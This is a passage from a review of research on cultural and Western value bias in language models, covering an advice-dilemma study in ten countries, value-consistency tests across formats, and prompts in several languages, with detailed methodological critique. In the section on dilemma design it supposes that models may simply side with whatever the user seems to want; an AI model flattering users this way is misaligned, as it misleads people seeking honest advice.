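Weak alignment in free text would also be hard to interpret. In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025) point out that generating a response typical of some group is harder than recognizing one, because there are so many more possible outputs. A model that writes unconvincing answers for Indians may therefore know enough about India but have trouble generating responses. The paper instead had four models infer people's backgrounds from their behavior, using records of which parts of English book reviews readers in India, Mexico and the United States found difficult.

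### Individualist advice in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary use. In early 2026, Jeripity Venkata put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a recently married woman's husband and both families expect her to leave her job. In another, the writer's family is planning a marriage to someone the writer feels nothing for. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

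For the United States, the models received the dilemmas in English with no country named. For the other nine countries, they received them in three forms: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. That makes 30 answers for the United States and 90 for each of the others, or 840 in total. (Nigeria's local-language version was also in English.)

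Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings. For comparison, he matched each dilemma to one of five World Values Survey questions, such as one that the paper describes as measuring attitudes to divorce. He converted each country's average answer x to the same five-point range:

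anchor = 1 + 4 × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

According to the paper, x_min and x_max are the ends of the survey question's answer scale. The bias is the rating minus the anchor, and it is positive when the advice is more individualist than the survey answers.

The average bias was +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. It was largest, at about +1.8, in the dilemmas about women's careers and arranged marriage. The only topic with a clearly negative value (−0.26) was whether to challenge a manager, where the models tended to recommend caution.

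The paper's published ratings and anchors also make it possible to calculate each country's averages, which match the biases it reports for individual countries to within about 0.02.

| Country | Average rating of the advice | Average survey anchor | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
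| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The paper names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest bias, but Russia, China and Brazil all had a larger bias than India. More importantly, the advice for the United States was 0.65 points more individualist than Americans' own survey answers, while the average bias for the other nine countries was 0.77. Most of the overall bias therefore isn't a difference between Western and non-Western users.

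This has two possible explanations. The models may be more individualist in their advice than even Americans are, much as they fell outside the range of real countries on the cultural map. Or ratings of advice and survey answers may have different zero points. Someone can tell an interviewer that divorce is rarely justifiable and still advise a miserable friend to leave. Nobody asked Nigerians or Americans to write advice on these ten dilemmas, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Having the same judges rate advice written by people in each country would make the comparison much fairer.

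### Problems with the anchors, the dilemmas and the judges

Several of the survey anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, including China's and Mexico's on questioning authority and Nigeria's and Japan's on divorce. Under the formula the paper describes, a national average could reach 5.00 only if every respondent chose the most extreme answer. More likely, the calculation used the lowest and highest national averages as the endpoints. That would stretch the differences between countries and make the biases at both extremes, for Nigeria and Japan, look larger than they are.

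According to the anchors, Indians (2.39) are also slightly more accepting of divorce than Germans (2.35) and Americans (2.10). This is hard to believe, and the number in the data may belong to a different survey question. India's anchor on women's careers is also inconsistent, at 2.08 in the paper's worked example and 1.00 in its table.

The reversal for Japan depends heavily on these numbers. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have absorbed an outdated stereotype of a group-oriented Japan. However, the advice to Japanese users had almost the same average rating as the advice to Mexicans and Chinese. Japan differs in its anchor, which at 4.11 is the highest of the ten. He shows that the reversal remains without the three dilemmas on marriage and women's careers, but two of the other seven use an anchor for religion that is also 5.00.

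In most of the dilemmas, the writer already wants the individualist option, as in "I do not want to give up my career" or "I genuinely need help". A model that supports whatever the user seems to want will therefore look individualist. The dilemmas lack the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item, such as a woman who would like to leave her career for her family while her ambitious friends urge her to stay. Given both kinds of dilemma, a model that merely sides with the user would give individualist advice in the first and collectivist advice in the second.

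In the dilemma about therapy, a doctor has already recommended treatment for severe anxiety, and the family objects. Advice to follow the doctor counts as individualist, although the reason for it may be more medical than individualist.

The two judges, both language models, are another source of error. Their ratings correlated at only 0.58, so they shared about a third of their variation. The prompt included the answer but not the dilemma. It also named the user's country, which could have led the judges to rate the same text differently for an Indian and a German. The judges may also share the bias they are supposed to detect. Jeripity Venkata worries that this inflated the scores, but it could also have lowered them if a judge treats personal choice as the default and calls individualist advice "balanced".

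The judges also rated other qualities, with ambiguous instructions. The prompt asked for a "family_score" but defined 5 as strongly individualist on every scale. The average of 2.77 could mean that the models neglected the family or that they leaned toward it, and the paper describes it both ways.

The finding is more modest without the anchors, but the average rating was still above the "balanced" point of 3 in all ten countries, and the advice to Nigerians (3.91) was nearly as individualist as the advice to Americans (4.23). The models did adapt to some users, as advice to Indians averaged 3.04, far below the rest. But India and Nigeria have similar anchors, so if the anchors are roughly right for those two, the models responded to something other than how collectivist each country is. Writing in the local language made little difference once the prompt named the country. It made Claude's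 advice more collectivist by 0.14 and Gemini's more individualist by 0.14, and it had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's.

The advice study is evidence that the three models share a lean toward individualist advice, and option order and labels can't affect the result because the answers are free text. Khan and colleagues' cover-letter test also avoided those survey effects, but it had no human benchmark. The advice study has one, but that benchmark is too unreliable to show how far the models are from people in any country.

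### Do survey answers predict what models write and choose?

A model that gives Western answers in a survey and individualist advice in a conversation may have one underlying tendency or two unrelated ones. To find out which, researchers have to test the same model in several formats and compare the results. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 open-weight configurations (each a model with its settings) this way, using 5,144 situations that included everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI.

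Each model rated the possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote a free-text answer. The researchers scored the answers in each format on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and self-direction. The models also took his 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each item describes a person in a sentence or two, for example someone who likes to be free to plan his own activities. Respondents say how much each person is like them, from "not at all like me" to "very much like me".

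For each model, the researchers ranked the ten values in each format and correlated the rankings. The table gives the typical (median) result.

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

The last figure, a median of 0.04, covers 14 configurations. With only ten values to rank, a single model's correlation would vary by about 0.33 on either side of zero by chance, so one low correlation would be weak evidence. The median over 14 configurations is stronger evidence. The values a model rates highest in the questionnaire barely predict which values appear in its writing.

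Part of the gap comes from a difference in subject matter. The other three comparisons use the same situations in different formats, but the questionnaire's portraits don't correspond to any of them. A fairer test would turn the portraits into dilemmas, or the dilemmas into questionnaire items.

Free-text scoring is another weak point. The software behind the main results detected no value in 47% of the answers, while a different scoring model detected several values in 96% of the answers. Three human annotators who labeled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately. Chetvergov and colleagues had set a minimum share of answers that the software must be able to score, and no configuration reached it in all four collections of situations. They therefore treat the correlations that involve free text as provisional. Noisy scoring would weaken the correlation between two formats even if both reflected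 the same values.

The ratings and choices need no such software, and their results are more encouraging. Among the 17 configurations with enough data, the typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 met all the researchers' criteria for a consistent effect. The models also strongly preferred their own free answers when they later had to choose between them and prewritten responses. The median preference was 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, counting only choices that stayed the same when the options were swapped. The models could be recognizing their own style, but random answering can't produce a result like this.

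The top-ranked values also varied with the format. Averaged over the models, they were conformity and benevolence in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. These results are not evidence against a Western skew, even though one would not expect conformity and security to rank high in a model with strong self-expression values. The study includes no human answers to the same situations, and people in every country might rank those values just as high.

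Two other studies are consistent with the questionnaire result. Shen and colleagues also found weak correlations when they compared survey answers with ratings of everyday actions. According to *GYROval*, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found correlations below 0.3 between the values that models expressed and the choices they made in a donation task. A correlation of 0.3 means that one measure accounts for 9% of the variation in the other.

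These correlations are a serious problem for the claim that survey answers reveal values that guide a model's behavior. They are weaker evidence on whether the models share a skew. As with the noise-to-signal ratio, the models could all lean the same way on both measures even if the most tolerant model in the survey did not give the most individualist advice.

The link between questionnaires and concrete decisions can be weak in people too. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in value questionnaires and said which values mattered most in realistic situations from their own culture. Their questionnaire profiles only weakly matched those priorities, which could even reverse from one topic to another. The near-zero correlation in Chetvergov and colleagues'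 study would be more damaging if people who took the same questionnaire and wrote about the same situations were much more consistent.

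## Prompts in other languages and models built outside the West

Most of the surveys described so far were in English. A model questioned in English may draw mainly on what English speakers write, so the language of the test could produce a Western skew. Researchers have checked this by translating the questions and by testing models from developers outside the West. The results are hard to interpret because several different causes would produce the same outcome.

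### What each explanation predicts

A Western skew could enter a model at either stage of training. In pre-training, the model learns from text, much of it English. In post-training, its developer tunes it with example answers and human ratings, which are mostly in English for American models. The skew could also come from the test used to measure it.

| Explanation | If the prompt language changes | If the developer changes |
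|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text, with each language carrying its speakers' values | Answers move toward those speakers | Models trained on more Chinese or Arabic text lean less to the West |
| Pre-training text, with English dominating in every language | Little change | Little change if developers use similar web text |
| Post-training by American developers | Little change | Models tuned elsewhere lean less to the West |
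| English wording of the test | The skew weakens | Little change while the test stays in English |
| Order, labels and direction of the scales | Little change if the translation keeps them | Little change if models share the same preferences |

If neither the prompt's language nor the developer's country makes much difference to the skew, English-dominated training text and a response artifact that models share could each explain this without further assumptions. Post-training could also explain it if developers in other countries imitate American chatbots, for example by training on their answers.

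### Ten imagined citizens in four languages

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tried to separate the effects of pre-training and post-training. They reasoned that Danish prompts should produce Danish values if values come from pre-training text, even though only a tiny share of that text is Danish, and American values if they come from English-language post-training. They chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, and added English and Portuguese. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

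The researchers gave each model a prompt describing a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, and asked it to summarize the interviews rather than give its own opinions. The prompt named no country. The 35 topics came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and included abortion, army rule and whether men make better political leaders. Five phrasings of each topic and ten of the instructions made 1,750 possible prompts, and the researchers drew 300 of these for each model and language. Each combination of model and language yielded between 111 and 299 usable replies.

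GPT-3.5-turbo then labeled each imagined citizen as for, against or neither. If seven citizens were for, two against and one neither, the topic's score was 7/9, or 0.78. The human score was the share of survey respondents on the affirmative side of the scale. A model's cultural alignment with a population was the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. This design has no answer options whose order or labels could affect the results, but it measures how a model portrays a population, which may differ from the views it gives as its own.

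To test whether better language skills bring better alignment, Rystrøm and colleagues fitted a regression:

alignment = a(model) + 0.62 × consistency + b(family, language) × ability

Here a(model) is a separate starting level for each model, ability is its average score on standard tests in that language, and consistency is the correlation between its scores when asked about the same topics again. For Gemma, b was positive in all four languages. For the OpenAI models it varied:

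| Prompt language | b for the OpenAI models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 |

GPT models that were better at Dutch were worse at matching the values of Dutch speakers. In the published version, Rystrøm and colleagues added a third model family, AI2's OLMo, and found that its results were also inconsistent.

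Consistency had a much larger coefficient than ability, but noise explains part of that. If a model's scores correlate at only 0.25 with its scores on a repeat run, we can't expect them to correlate with any population's above √0.25 = 0.5. The best alignment in the study was about 0.4. Repeated random samples of people from the same country correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. The models were less consistent, especially outside English.

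A second regression compared each model's alignment with Americans to its alignment with the populations that speak the prompt's language. In English, all six models matched Americans better than they matched the wider group of English-speaking countries. Five of the six also leaned toward the United States in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

Neither prediction about the training stages held up across the languages. The Dutch result fits an effect of English-language post-training, but the Portuguese result does not. The amount of available text doesn't explain the pattern well either, since Danish has far fewer speakers than Dutch but produced less American bias. Some of the differences may be noise. The countries' own scores mostly correlate at 0.7 to 0.95, which makes the countries hard to tell apart. By a rough calculation, with 35 topics, the difference between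 a model's correlations with two such countries has a standard error of about 0.1.

The choice of languages also limits what the study can show about a Western skew. Denmark and the Netherlands are as WEIRD as the United States by most standards, so a lean toward the United States in Dutch responses is still a lean toward a Western country from another one. Tao and colleagues, who prompted in English for an average person's answers, had placed GPT-4-turbo closest to the Netherlands.

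### The same questions in eleven languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, covered far more of the world. They put 39 questions from the World Values Survey and all 24 from Hofstede's module to ten models in Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, Farsi, German, Hindi, Japanese, Brazilian Portuguese, Russian and Turkish. Native speakers checked and corrected the translations. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek-V3, and the tests ran between November 2024 and April 2025. Using four kinds of prompt, each run twelve times, they collected 332,640 answers.

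Changing the prompt language changed the models' answers but did not remove the skew. Regardless of the prompt language or where the developer was based, the answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a nationality in the prompt brought the answers closer to those of that country's people than switching to its language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. This is strong evidence against English wording as the main cause, and against the idea that models simply express the values of a language's speakers when prompted in that language.

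That list includes Japan, which is not a Western country. The four countries on it are the richest per person of the eleven, so the result fits the "rich" in WEIRD better than the "Western".

Neutral answers could also explain why the models resemble some countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe most of the answers as fairly neutral, with progressive views on selected topics such as social tolerance. Neutral answers will resemble those of any country whose averages lie near the middle of the scales. To rule this out, one would have to compare each country with a respondent who always chooses the midpoint. The progressive answers on tolerance are harder to explain this way, and they match the self-expression lean in the English-language studies.

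The translations also preserved one possible artifact. The researchers checked that the answer scales ran in the same order in every language. That is good practice for comparing languages, but a model that favors high numbers would do so equally in Hindi and in Dutch, so translation tests the effect of a question's wording but not of its layout.

The two researchers' review of earlier work includes a clear exception to the Western pattern. Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models in 35 languages for advice related to Hofstede's cultural dimensions. All five consistently favored long-term orientation, which is most typical of East Asian countries and much less typical of the United States.

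### Arabic sentences with a missing word

Researchers can also look for Western defaults in another language without using questionnaires. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 628 Arabic sentences from social media and removed a name, dish, drink, place or similar item from each. They then compared the probabilities 16 models assigned to Arab and Western words in the gap. The models all had Arabic training data and ranged from small Arabic-only systems to GPT-4, but they are now several generations old.

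For N Arab words a and M Western words b, the Cultural Bias Score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the Western word more probable:

CBS = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ P(bⱼ) > P(aᵢ) ]

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With 50 words of each kind, there are 2,500 comparisons per sentence. In 250 of the sentences the context was plainly Arab, such as a cook praising their own Arab cooking and saying what they made today. A model that took account of this context should score near zero, but the average scores were mostly between 40% and 60%, about the same as for sentences without an Arab context.

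Naous and colleagues interpret this as a preference for Western words. However, a model with no preference would score 50%. The scores are good evidence that the models ignored the context, but much weaker evidence that they default to Western words. They also depend on the word lists, since a model may rate a common Western dish as more likely than a rare Arab one in any sentence. This test has no option order or answer labels, but word frequency can distort its scores.

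The paper's most useful results concern the cause of the skew. Even models trained only on Arabic text scored high for Western skew. Several of them, such as AraBERT, are simple models that fill in missing words and were never tuned on human feedback, so American post-training can't explain their scores. The researchers then trained six models that only count sequences of up to four words, each on a different collection of Arabic text. The one trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by those trained on international news and web text. Those trained on local news and tweets had the lowest scores. The researchers point out that much of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects and that a lot of web text is machine-translated.

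This experiment varies the training text and keeps the test fixed. It shows that a model can learn Western content from text in a non-Western language. But it tests only foods, names and places, and a model that suggests a culturally inappropriate drink after prayer doesn't necessarily give Western answers to questions about divorce. We therefore can't infer from these scores how the same text would change answers to the World Values Survey.

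### When language matters more than the model

*Operationalizing Cultural Values in Language Models* (2025), the earlier Hofstede study by *GYROval*'s team (Didenko, Balakir and colleagues), found that switching the language changed the answers more than switching the model. If that held generally, a ranking of models from an English survey would be a poor guide to how they compare in another language.

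The comparison depends on how much the models differ, though. If they all give nearly the same answers, even a small effect of language will exceed the differences between them. The direction of the shift also matters, because a large shift could move a model's answers toward those of the new language's speakers, away from them, or further in the direction of the existing skew.

In *GYROval*, switching to Russian had a much smaller effect, and the size of the shift had no clear link to where a model came from. The four largest shifts were in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and two Russian GigaChat models, while models from Yandex, also a Russian company, hardly shifted.

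Other 2026 studies also disagree about how much language matters:

- *Knowing But Not Doing*: *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared American and Chinese models' value profiles across languages of a 40-item questionnaire. The correlations ran from 0.954 for Seed 1.6 to 0.991 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.
- *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*: *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave eight models 18 dilemmas in Korean and English. The choice profile moved by about 0.20 on average, and the answers were generally more extreme in English.

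- *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*: *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in 13 pairings of a language with a country. Naming the country often shifted answers substantially compared with using the language alone, though not always toward that country's people.

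These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. A correlation between two profiles stays high if every answer shifts by the same amount, but any shift appears as a change in choice probabilities. In the Korean study, models also switched from one option to the other on two to six of the dilemmas, so the language can change which option a model chooses as well as how strongly it favors that option.

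### Translations that change the question

When answers differ between languages, the translation may be responsible. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the World Values Survey's own versions of a question about "having casual sex" aren't equivalent. The German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships and the Arabic version to sex outside a formal marriage, so a person with stable views could accept one and reject the other.

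This affects the English-only studies too. Egyptians answered the Arabic question, so comparing their answers with a model's answers to the English one mixes a difference in values with a difference in wording. Asking the model in Arabic makes that comparison fairer, but the model's Arabic and English answers are then harder to compare with each other.

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much the choice of translation matters by giving models a political questionnaire in its official Spanish and French versions and again in machine translation. Average answers to the two versions correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 for nearly every model, although the correlation for GPT-3.5 in French was 0.83. The broad differences between languages mostly remained, but Mistral Large's economic shift between English and Spanish shrank from −1.72 to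 −1.19 and was no longer robust to the choice of questions. The choice of translation seems to have a modest effect on the overall pattern and a larger one on any single model's position.

### Chinese and Arabic models tested in English

Nguyen and Ahmad treat the Chinese Qwen and Yi models' lean toward self-expression values as a sign that the skew comes at least as much from the survey as from the training data. That inference assumes that a Chinese model has learned mainly Chinese values. Qwen's training text includes a great deal of English, which English prompts are the most likely to draw on. The training data could therefore explain the result just as well. The result counts mainly against explanations that depend on American staff or raters.

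AceGPT could have been more informative because it combines mostly English pre-training with Arabic post-training. Its developers tuned Llama 2, an American model, on Arabic instructions. A clear Western lean would have pointed to the pre-training or the test, while a clear move toward Arab countries would have pointed to the post-training. But AceGPT has no position on the map, so it supports neither conclusion.

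There is also evidence that a model's values depend on who developed it. In their review, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite Buyl and colleagues, who found that Western models align more with traditionally Western values than Chinese models do. They also found that prompts in Chinese led to more favorable views of political figures who support Chinese values. These findings are compatible with a shared skew on tolerance, since models can give similar answers about divorce but different ones about politicians. They do make "regardless of origin" too broad a description of models' values in general.

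### How general the skew is, and what could cause it

The eleven-language study makes it unlikely that the skew is limited to English prompts or American companies' models. The models it tested, including DeepSeek's as well as OpenAI's, leaned toward the same few rich countries in Hindi, Farsi and Arabic as in English. There is much less evidence on models both pre-trained and post-trained mainly in a non-Western language, although such models could best test the training-data explanation.

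The cause remains open because the two remaining explanations predict the same result. Chinese and American developers train their models on much of the same web text, and the dominance of English in that text would skew both groups of models in a similar way. Researchers also give the models questionnaires with the same scales running in the same direction, so a shared preference for certain answers would have the same effect. Jeripity Venkata's advice study weakens the second explanation, because the local language made little difference there too, even though free-text answers have no scale. The Arabic text collections show that the first explanation is plausible, but so far only for dishes, names and places.
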